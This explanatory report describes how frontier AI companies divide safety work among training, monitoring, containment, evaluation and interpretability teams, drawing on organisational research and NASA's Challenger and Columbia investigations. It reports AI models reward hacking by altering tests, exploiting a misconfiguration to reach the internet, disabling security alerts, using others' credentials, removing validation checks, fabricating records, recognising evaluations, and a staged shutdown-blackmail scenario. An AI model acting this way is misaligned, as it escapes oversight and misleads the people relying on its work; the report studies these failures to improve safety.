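# How AI companies divide safety work on frontier models, and how they handle trade-offs between checks

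## The checks on a frontier model and the teams that run them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those in OpenAI's GPT-6 series or Anthropic's Claude series. The companies that build these models try to keep them from doing harm, and they divide that work among specialists. Some train the model to behave well, while others test it, study its internals, monitor its use or secure the computers it runs on. A check is any activity meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from a model, such as testing it or restricting its access to the internet. A specialist team is a group responsible for one kind of check or risk.

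By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all twelve include safeguards for released models, eleven commit to protecting models from theft, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. These counts don't measure how well companies keep their commitments.

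Companies group the work in different ways. In December 2023 OpenAI had three safety teams, divided largely by how far ahead each one looked, as Axios reported in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). One team dealt with existing products, a preparedness team of four tested the strongest models under development, and a "superalignment" team studied future systems more capable than people. Fourteen months later OpenAI (2025) described a division by task. A preparedness team measured and forecast dangerous capabilities, research teams worked on making models reliable, and platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, enforced them and passed what they learned back to the researchers.

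In *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says companies can map safety work by function, by stage of the model's life, or by the methods an attacker would use, and advises them to start with functions. Mapping by stage is better for seeing which team depends on which, though, because what a team needs from the others changes from one stage to the next.

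### Stages and gates

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, describes the stages its own models go through. In the research stage, staff train and test a model inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments). In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access to it. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, and senior safety committees may look at the result.

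Such a review is a gate, meaning that a training run, internal use or release may proceed only after a decision. For example, if reviewers find that monitors cannot catch a new model's unsafe actions, they can keep employees from using the model until the monitors improve.

Gates now come earlier in a model's development. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warned that risks have begun to emerge during development itself. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case (an evidence-based argument about risk), before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

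During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies most on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the system around it. OpenAI stopped trusting sandboxes alone after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### During training

Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model gets a high score in a way nobody wanted, such as by altering the test that its code is supposed to pass. OpenAI advises developers to clean up the training tasks, using both AI agents and manual review, and to adjust graders to penalise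 such exploits, according to The Indian Express's summary in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The alignment team produces checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at successive points in training. To know what to correct, the team needs reports from the people who test and monitor those checkpoints. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misbehaviour from step to step of a training run and uses them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause it.

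Information security keeps intruders out of a company's systems. Much of the job is protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. Containment uses technical barriers, such as a virtual machine with no route to the internet, to limit what a model can reach while people train, test or use it. OpenAI trains its frontier models behind several such barriers, without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out. The security team needs recent checkpoints from the training team for this work, because a barrier that held against last year's model may not hold against this year's.

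Monitoring is meant to catch failures in other safeguards. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The incident shows why layered checks are useful, although the account of how well they worked is OpenAI's own. The company says its monitors now cover all activity by frontier research models. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A separate control can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and output also stops if that control becomes unavailable.

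A monitor is often another AI model. It examines what the monitored model does and, where it can, the model's chain of thought. This is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. For example, a model asked to repair a program might first write down which file it suspects. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes in its chain of thought that it is going to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing this down.

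The monitoring team depends on decisions made by the training team. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asked developers to keep the chain of thought hidden from automated graders, so that training does not produce models that evade chain-of-thought monitoring. The monitoring team also depends on the security team for trustworthy records. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts where no person or AI agent can alter them.

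### Before anyone uses it for real work

There are two kinds of evaluation. Capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Companies compare the results with thresholds in their policies, and a model that crosses a threshold must have stronger safeguards. The misuse and security teams need those results to know how much protection to build. Behaviour evaluation measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it works around an explicit refusal of permission or conceals an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task.

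OpenAI measures behaviour with fixed tests, observation of real use, and auditor agents. An auditor agent is an AI model with a large computing budget that keeps changing a task to try to bring out misconduct. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and making up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. When auditors find something that the fixed tests missed, the evaluators write a fixed test for it.

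These checks are weaker if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, because its test behaviour may then be unrepresentative. For example, a model that spots invented customer data may treat the "customer" differently from a real one. OpenAI found that models that showed a lot of what it calls metagaming (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Tests can evidently make models look worse than they are in production, as well as better. But models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, which suggests that the tests are more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often one of them will misbehave.

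Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the internal numerical states from which it computes its output. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic built a tool that turns activations into readable text and used it while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one staged scenario, the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the text the tool produced from its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context".

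Across 16 evaluations, the tool put test recognition above 5 percent in 10, while recognition in the model's written reasoning stayed near zero in most of them. This makes a passed test weaker evidence for an evaluation team. However, Anthropic trained the tool to produce text from which a second component could rebuild the original activations, and text can do this and read plausibly without accurately describing the model's reasoning.

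Interpretability work needs the weights or the activations, which security teams guard most closely, so outsiders have to negotiate access. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs under an agreement that ITPro covered in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI says its outside assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation.

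### Staff use and release

Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can connect it to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November post. The model can then do serious damage, and the monitoring team can see how it behaves on real work. In one case that a test designer would have been unlikely to anticipate, an employee told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover the monitoring system's notifications and disabled security alerts.

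Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar set of checks. The company reviews models before deploying them internally. After deployment, it uses automated monitoring to examine past activity, along with measures that can block an action before it takes effect: security for the weights, sandboxes, review of proposed code changes, and classifiers (models that screen for dangerous content or actions). The teams support different parts of the company's overall argument. Alignment assessment supports the claim that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, while monitoring and blocking support the claim that the company would probably limit the harm if the model were misaligned after all.

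Misuse safeguards, which become prominent at release, stop customers from using a model to cause harm. They consist of usage policies, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers, and investigation of suspicious accounts. The team responsible for them needs the capability evaluators' findings on what malicious users could do with the model, and needs people inside or outside the company to attack the safeguards. Its work produces blocked requests, closed accounts and many alerts. OpenAI examines alerts from internal use before it releases a model, and it has outside parties test its most capable models and their protections. Evidence from customers' use goes back to the risk assessors, who under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* may reassess a model after release.

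### How a team's number can improve while the model gets no safer

Each of these teams usually tracks its work with a local measure, a number that shows how well that one team is doing, such as the share of attacks that get past a safeguard. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports one for attempts to extract a model's hidden chain of thought, which a rival could use to train a copy without the safeguards. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. This is a large improvement on one problem in an internal test, but it does not show whether the same model can get out of a sandbox.

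Anthropic had a measure for one part of its defences against biological weapons, the search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding them that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do so. It recorded the goal as complete in October in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But when it set the goal, the classifiers in those defences were not running on one large channel, the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. A setting for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts there, as Clubic reported in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*.

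The gap lasted eleven months and covered about 50,000 contractors and some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later ran the exchanges through a classifier, set aside deliberate safety tests, reviewed the remaining external conversations by hand, and found no clearly worrying misuse. Making the classifier much harder to fool during those months would not have protected that channel, because the classifier was turned off there, and a score for resisting jailbreaks would not have shown this.

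Two teams can have competing needs even when both are doing their jobs properly. For example, to measure how much damage a model could do in a cyberattack, an evaluation team has to switch off the safeguards that block such attacks. Otherwise it will measure the safeguards instead. The security team needs the unprotected model isolated from every real computer.

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents, three of which the company disclosed on July 30, 2026. All four took place in cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models ran without their cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open to them.

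Testing a model without its safeguards is safe as long as the isolation holds, and if the isolation fails, a model that still refuses to attack will probably do little harm. The danger came from missing safeguards combined with failed isolation, which a measure of one team's work could easily miss. An evaluation team judged on how much capability its tests bring out scores better with the safeguards off. A security team responsible for its own company's network may not measure the security of a partner's test environment at all, so both teams could report good results despite the danger.

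Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Part of the cause therefore lies with the people who train the models, as well as with those who isolate them. The first search for incidents, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth because it left out a set of tests that also turned out to have had internet access.

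Leaving the safeguards on would not solve the problem, because safeguards that block a model's actions also limit what researchers can learn about how it would act without them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Testers also don't always want to isolate the model. In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, again without cyber safeguards, and it also took unauthorised actions. Someone has to decide which protections may be off at the same time, and neither the evaluation team nor the security team sees enough of the other's work to decide alone.

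## Deciding where one team's work ends and the next begins

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened at the boundary between two jobs, testing the models and isolating them. A single cyber team in charge of both might have noticed the danger sooner, but it would have had other gaps, perhaps in its knowledge of the biology team's work. Every division of labour leaves some work between teams, and whoever designs one partly chooses where those gaps will be.

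Companies can divide safety work by technique, by type of risk, by stage of development or by model. They often combine these approaches, but the strengths and weaknesses of each are easier to see when it is considered separately.

### Four ways to divide the work

Dividing by technique puts people who use the same methods on the same team, such as interpretability, evaluation or security. Interpretability researchers can then check each other's work and build one set of tools for every model and every risk. This division works less well for problems that need two techniques at once, like a test that is safe only if the isolation holds. Findings can also go unaddressed, as when an interpretability team discovers that a model recognises a test and reports this to evaluators who have no time to rebuild it. A manager can spot this kind of gap by looking for findings that one team has passed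 on and nobody has resolved, or for incidents that happened while every team's own figures looked fine.

If the company divides by risk instead, one team handles biological weapons, another cyberattacks, and another self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build more capable successors. A biologist who knows which steps defeat a novice can then both write the test and tell an engineer on the same team which questions a classifier must block. But some dangers come from a combination of abilities. OpenAI gave an example in the company survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies. A model that is very good at hacking and can also work alone for long periods could plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, if it were inclined to. A cyber team would test the hacking and a self-improvement team might test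 the long solo work, but it isn't obvious who would test whether the model is inclined toward escape or sabotage.

Shared systems are another weak point of this division. A biology team may own an excellent classifier but not control every place it has to run, such as Anthropic's contractor platforms. Signs of trouble include incidents that fit none of the company's risk categories, and several teams building the same tool with different settings.

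When safety work is divided by stage, one team is responsible for the model during training, another while employees use it, and another at release, so each gate has an obvious owner. But changes made to the model between stages can be missed. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor fine-tuning changes (small amounts of further training) to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the version it tested and the one it released, and that its summary of the model hadn't mentioned them. These changes were probably harmless, but a larger one could be missed in the same way.

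Evidence can also arrive too late to inform a decision. OpenAI said in the survey that outside safety tests finished only after employees were already using the model widely, so the findings couldn't affect the decision to allow that use. When the division of work between teams is failing, test reports describe a different version of the model from the one people are using, or no one checks at one gate whether the previous gate's conditions were met. The training staff may also hear about a fault after they have moved on to another model.

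A company can also give each model its own team, with evaluators, interpretability researchers and security engineers on loan from their home groups. They all study the same model and can settle most questions by talking to each other. This arrangement works less well for anything that outlasts a release, such as the sandboxes, the stored records, and older models that customers still use after the team has dispersed. The same fault may appear in two successive models, or each new team may write its tests from scratch.

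Specialists on loan can also fall behind in their own subject. Thomas Allen, who studied engineering laboratories at MIT, argued that engineers should stay in specialist departments when their field changes quickly and the project is long, and should join project teams when their tasks depend heavily on one another. Frontier safety work has fast-changing methods, which favours departments, and interdependent tasks, which favours project teams. But releases are fairly short projects, so lending people does less harm than it would on a ten-year aircraft programme.

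### Which jobs belong together

How much two teams need each other depends on the kind of work that passes between them. The American sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967).

In pooled interdependence, two groups contribute to the same result without using each other's work. A biology evaluation and a cyber evaluation may share a computing budget and inform the same release decision, but neither has to wait for the other. Thompson thought common rules were usually enough to coordinate such groups. The two evaluation teams could agree, for example, on how to report uncertainty.

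In sequential interdependence, one group's output is the other's input. For example, the training team produces a checkpoint and the evaluation team tests it. The teams need a schedule as well as rules, because a late checkpoint delays the test.

In reciprocal interdependence, work passes back and forth between groups. For example, evaluators find that a model conceals its mistakes, trainers try to correct this, and the evaluators have to test again, partly because the correction may have taught the model to conceal them better. Nobody can know in advance how many rounds this will take, so the two groups have to adjust to each other as they go, which Thompson considered the most demanding kind of coordination. He expected organisations to put reciprocally dependent jobs in the same unit first, then sequential ones, and pooled ones last.

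Putting teams that depend on each other into one unit is good advice, but it is hard to follow for frontier models because so many teams do. Evaluators depend on interpretability researchers to tell them whether a test was believable, and the researchers depend on evaluators for situations worth studying. Trainers can make a model harder to monitor, and what the monitors catch changes the training. If a company put all the teams that depend on each other into one unit, the unit would contain nearly the whole safety staff and a good part of the research staff.

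Companies also have a reason to keep some of these people apart. In *Organization and environment*, Lawrence and Lorsch (1967) studied American firms in the chemical, food and packaging industries. An article they published the same year helped establish contingency theory, the view that the best structure for an organisation depends on its circumstances.

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch, both at Harvard Business School, used interviews and questionnaires to compare ten firms: six plastics makers, two food companies and two container makers. They measured differentiation, meaning how much departments differed in their goals, time horizons, formality and ways of dealing with people. Research staff at a plastics firm might wait years for a result, for example, while production managers worried about this week's output. They also measured integration, the quality of cooperation between departments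 that had to work together. They then compared both with the firms' profits, sales and new products.

According to Antoine Buteau's summary, *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch*, high-performing plastics firms, whose technology and markets were changing quickly, had both highly differentiated departments and strong integration between them. Successful container firms, which worked in a more stable industry, had less differentiation. The plastics result is interesting because the more two departments within a firm differed, the worse they tended to cooperate. The best plastics firms achieved both partly by employing integrators, people whose main job was to connect the departments, and by having managers argue disagreements out openly. Buteau also notes that integrators in the more successful firms had influence more because of their knowledge than their rank.

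Frontier AI looks much more like the plastics industry than the container industry. On this evidence, a company should let its evaluators stay suspicious and its trainers stay keen on fixing things, and pay for people who can work with both. Merging the two groups to avoid hand-offs might reduce the difference that made the evaluators useful.

But Lawrence and Lorsch compared only ten manufacturers in the 1960s, with just two firms in each industry outside plastics. Their comparison shows which structures went with success, but successful firms may have been able to afford more integrators. Henry Tosi, Ramon Aldag and Ronald Storey later checked Lawrence and Lorsch's uncertainty questionnaire against figures on how volatile industries were, and found only weak agreement. So the general idea is more dependable than any exact rule about how much specialisation suits a given environment.

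Team boundaries can also shape what the teams build. In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication, an idea now called Conway's law. He described eight people who had to write two compilers (programs that translate code into instructions for a machine). Five people worked on the first compiler, which ended up running in five phases, and three worked on the second, which ended up running in three.

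Later researchers tested the idea on larger systems. Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin compared pairs of similar software products, one written by a company and the other by a loose group of open-source volunteers. In every pair, the volunteers' product was more modular, meaning a change to one part was less likely to affect the rest. Manuel Sosa, Steven Eppinger and Craig Rowles studied the 54 teams that designed a jet engine. They identified 569 places where one team's component affected another's and asked the teams whom they had talked to. For 220 of these, the teams reported no corresponding technical exchange. These gaps were more likely when the two components belonged to different subsystems.

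The pattern has exceptions. Lyra Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies and found that communication and technical structure usually matched inside firms, but often did not in open collaborative projects, where people could see each other's work directly. They also argued that in fast-changing industries a firm does better if its staff know about more than they are responsible for. That seems the most useful lesson for safety teams. An evaluator who doesn't run the sandboxes should still know enough about them to ask whether one is really closed.

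None of these researchers studied AI safety teams. But if the pattern holds there, a company whose biology and cyber teams rarely talk will tend to build separate biology and cyber classifiers, and nobody will have tested them on a request that is dangerous only because it combines the two subjects.

### One test result under four structures

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a new model that a few hundred of its employees are using. In one test, the model follows an instruction to leave certain files alone. But in a fifth of the runs, its chain of thought includes a guess that the files are fake, so the result may be weaker evidence than it seemed of how the model would treat real files.

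Someone has to use interpretability tools to find out whether the model's guess that it is being tested changes what it does. Someone also has to make the test files more convincing and run the test again. Another task is to search the training data for whatever taught the model to spot tests, and decide whether to change it. Someone has to compare the test results with how the model behaves in employees' real work, which may show that the monitoring needs tightening. Finally, someone has to rewrite the risk assessment that relied on the test and give it to the person who decides on the release.

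The table counts a hand-off each time this work passes from one team to another, or to the person who decides. The counts are for jobs done in that order, with each succeeding at the first attempt, and they exclude any retesting if the trainers change the model.

| Division | Who must act | Hand-offs | Where the finding may get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By technique | Evaluation, interpretability, training and monitoring teams | 6 | Between any two teams, if the next one has other priorities |
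| By risk | Cyber, biology and self-improvement teams, plus the training team | 11 | With the team that found it, if it doesn't tell the others |
| By stage | Release, training and employee-use teams | 4 | On the way back to trainers who have started another model |
| By model | The model's own team | 1, plus 1 for each other model team that needs the warning | When the team breaks up |

The division by technique requires six hand-offs. The evaluators send the finding to the interpretability team, get it back, and rebuild the test. They pass it to the trainers, who pass it to the monitoring team. The monitoring team returns its comparison to the evaluators, who send the new assessment to the person who decides. If the interpretability team reports that the new files still look fake to the model, each further round adds two hand-offs, so three rounds would bring the total to ten. Thompson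 calls this kind of back-and-forth reciprocal interdependence, and here it is split between two teams.

When safety work is divided by risk, a cyber team that ran the test can do most of the work itself, because it has its own evaluators, interpretability researchers and monitors. It needs only three hand-offs: one to the trainers, whom it has to involve because the company trains the model only once, one back from them, and one to the person who decides. But the model may also recognise the biology and self-improvement tests. If the cyber team warns both of those teams and each goes through the same steps, the total rises to eleven. If it keeps the finding to itself, it can close the matter after three, so the structure looks quickest when it has failed to warn the other teams, whose assessments still rest on tests the model may have recognised.

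If teams are divided by stage, the release team does the interpretability work, rebuilds the test, and sends the finding to the training team, which passes it to the team watching employees' use. That team sends its comparison back to the release team, which gives its assessment to the person who decides. This takes four hand-offs. If each model has its own team, only the last hand-off is needed, because everyone else involved is on the same team. But the team working on the next model may be using the same unconvincing files.

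Evaluation involves fewer hand-offs and goes fastest when the model's own team does it, but the evaluators then work alongside people who have spent months preparing the model for release. A company could reasonably accept some delay to keep the two groups somewhat separate.

For most companies that release several frontier models a year, it probably makes sense to keep specialists in home groups, lend them to each release, and name one person to follow any finding that involves more than one team until somebody has dealt with it. That person is an integrator in Lawrence and Lorsch's sense, and should know enough about evaluations and training to tell when a team's answer closes the ticket without resolving the problem. The home groups keep the tests and the lessons after the release team breaks up. This takes more staff time than any of the pure arrangements, and a company with ten safety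 staff may not have enough people to do it.

### What companies say about their safety teams

Outsiders can't easily tell how large these teams are. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name the teams working mainly on technical safety research, describe their scope, and estimate the number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. Five of the nine companies it graded returned the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The answers are self-reported, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026.

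Z.ai, the only company to give a number, said its Safety Center had ten or more technical staff working on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers. Anthropic's list included alignment science, interpretability, a frontier red team (which attacks models to find their weaknesses) and safeguards. Meta named an AI security team and a group covering preparedness, red teaming and alignment, which it placed in its Superintelligence Labs (MSL). The published survey contains no answer from Google DeepMind to this question.

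OpenAI gave the most detail about how its teams were organized. It named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for safety systems and Mia Glaese for alignment, and listed eight subteams and projects. Most of these are techniques, such as interpretability and alignment evaluations. Preparedness and dangerous capability evaluations are listed separately, and the list doesn't show which would be responsible if a cyber test gave a doubtful result.

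These answers give a little information about how companies divide the work and almost none about how much of it they do. A listed team may have fifty people or three. The few team sizes that journalists have reported for OpenAI are small. The mission alignment team, for example, had seven people when the company disbanded it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The published survey also contains mistakes. The explanation under OpenAI's name of whether it changed a model after testing discusses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and is plainly Google DeepMind's answer.

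For companies that didn't reply, the only account is the institute's own reading of public evidence. It credited Alibaba Cloud with two layers of safety work, one in the team that builds its Qwen models and one in the company's security team. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The survey was soon out of date for OpenAI. In July, the company merged safety with research, and its head of safety, Heidecke, was leaving, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). In August, journalists and the company disagreed about whether the Preparedness team still existed.

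OpenAI created a team in October 2023 to assess severe risks and find ways to reduce them before deployment. These included persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and models that could copy or adapt themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). Because one team covered several risks, it could in principle notice when two of them combined.

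The Financial Times reported in mid-August 2026 that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks. It said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's subjects, with separate people responsible for biology and for cyber. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. She thought the main change was that no single team now had a full view of the risks.

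OpenAI denied it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial to her article and acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team, but didn't say how it knew. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement word for word, so the three outlets are effectively one source for the denial. According to Constantin, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

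Both sides describe senior people who are each responsible for a subject, and nobody disputes that the work continues or that Scandinaro has moved on. According to Infobae, he now concentrates on AI that can improve itself without human help. The two sides disagree about whether a team still connects the subject leads. Such a team would have staff whose first priority is Preparedness, a shared plan, and someone below the head of safety whose job covers all the subjects. In its statement, OpenAI said who the leads report to, but not whether they share any staff or who, if anyone, replaced Scandinaro.

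Engadget reports that OpenAI described the change as part of "streamlining" before a stock market listing, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* gives another explanation from Greg Brockman, the company's president, who said the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

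Both explanations could be true. Streamlining should leave fewer people working on catastrophic risk, while integration should leave about as many but place them closer to the engineers. Headcounts from before and after the change would help distinguish the two, but OpenAI gave none in the June survey.

If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI has taken the work of its one catastrophic-risk team, divided it by risk, and moved it into other teams. A cyber lead who works among security engineers can get a weak barrier fixed in an afternoon, whereas a separate Preparedness team would have to file a request and wait. Staff in the other teams also can't treat catastrophic risk as somebody else's job. But it will probably be harder to compare and combine work on different risks. Three leads may set different standards for what counts as worrying, and each reports to a manager who has other things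 to deliver.

If OpenAI is right, the leads still have a common head who can hold them to one standard, and they may also still share staff. Jain is then what Lawrence and Lorsch call the integrator, if she has time for it. A head of safety also has to deal with product problems and staffing, whereas Scandinaro's old job was to think about these risks and little else. The arrangement would be more reliable if someone below Jain still had that job.

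What happened to OpenAI's mission alignment team suggests that tracking the work is a better way to judge such changes than tracking the people. Platformer reported that OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other teams and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. He had left the company by August, according to Calcalist. These moves show little about whether anyone was still doing the team's work.

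For Preparedness, the work to watch is whatever doesn't fit under cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or self-improvement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed further areas to study, including sandbagging (a model deliberately doing worse on a test than it could) and models undermining their own safeguards. A model that recognises when it is being tested raises similar worries about all three subjects. The alignment groups in the June survey may well cover this. But it should be clear who would have to tell all three leads that their evidence had become weaker if such a test result arrived the week before a release.

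## Making a safety team independent: lessons from spaceflight, submarines and airliners

A team whose budget comes from the people who want a release will find it harder to tell the company's safety leads, a week before that release, that their evidence has become weaker. A team is independent to the degree that its budget, its members' careers and its reporting line do not depend on the people whose work it checks. AI companies have published little about how much independence their safety teams need. Spaceflight, submarines and airliners provide decades of experience, including official investigations of what went wrong when checkers had too little independence.

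### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings were meant to seal the gap between two segments. The morning was unusually cold, which made the O-rings slower to seal.

Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned Marshall officials about the cold. According to a history of the center, *Power to Explore*, company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected the engineers' calls for a delay.

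The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, was surprised that after many hours of testimony no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference on the evening before the launch, and none of them sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown.

NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency, and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. Most of the safety offices at the Kennedy launch site reported to supervisors responsible for getting the shuttle ready.

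These offices missed a fairly plain trend. In the first nine shuttle flights, only one O-ring in this type of joint showed damage. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the missions had O-ring damage. Marshall's reliability director, Wiley Bunn, told the commission that his staff had the data but had never put it together.

One of NASA's checks had probably made the damage worse. Technicians tested the joints for leaks with pressurised gas, and NASA had raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. At that pressure the test gas sometimes blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings, and hot gas could reach the rings through those holes during launch. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, had heard from his managers that the higher pressure would reduce the erosion. Nobody told him that NASA had been using that pressure since about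 the time the damage became frequent.

The commission blamed the structure for much of this, but safety staff can also make themselves less useful. In 1983 the shuttle programme stopped requiring NASA's centers to report flight safety problems and trends to its managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Johnson's own director of safety had submitted the change, to streamline reporting as the shuttle entered routine operation.

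In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan questioned part of the commission's account. She studied the records and argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives as many people had concluded. Each time the O-rings came back with more damage than expected, engineers analysed it, found reasons to think the joint still had enough margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. They then judged the next flight's damage against this new standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

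The commission thought an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. Vaughan's work gives reason to doubt this, because independent staff who read the same analyses might have accepted them too. The trend was also much easier to see after the accident. Suppose an AI company predicts that a new model will recognise tests in 1 percent of runs, finds that it does so in 5 percent, and decides this is tolerable. If the next model reaches 8 percent, a reviewer who compares it only with the last model will see a small increase. Comparing it with the original prediction as well would remind the reviewer that nobody has yet explained why that prediction was wrong.

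### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and be independent of the programmes. NASA created a headquarters office in July 1986. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its head never got that authority, and safety staff at the centers still depended on the programmes for money. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, criticised this in 1990. Reviewers found in 1999 and again in 2002 that the safety staff were not independent enough.

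In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the images that might have shown it. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven crew members.

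The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA had inverted the burden of proof by not requiring its managers to show that the shuttle was safe. The engineers had relied on a damage model called Crater, although the foam that hit the shuttle was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. The safety staff did not question the engineers' use of the model.

They were in a poor position to do so. The shuttle programme bought safety services from the centers, so it decided how much checking to pay for. One manager at Johnson held four safety roles across the center, the programme and headquarters. This manager advised the programme on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, and so had to independently assess their own work.

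The headquarters safety office had formal power because it signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, but it had too few engineers to do its own detailed analysis. The board wrote that in meetings the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". Safety staff could either approve the programme's work or challenge it while badly prepared.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident, despite all the changes it had made since 1986. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. Vaughan, who advised the board, had described the same process with Challenger's O-rings.

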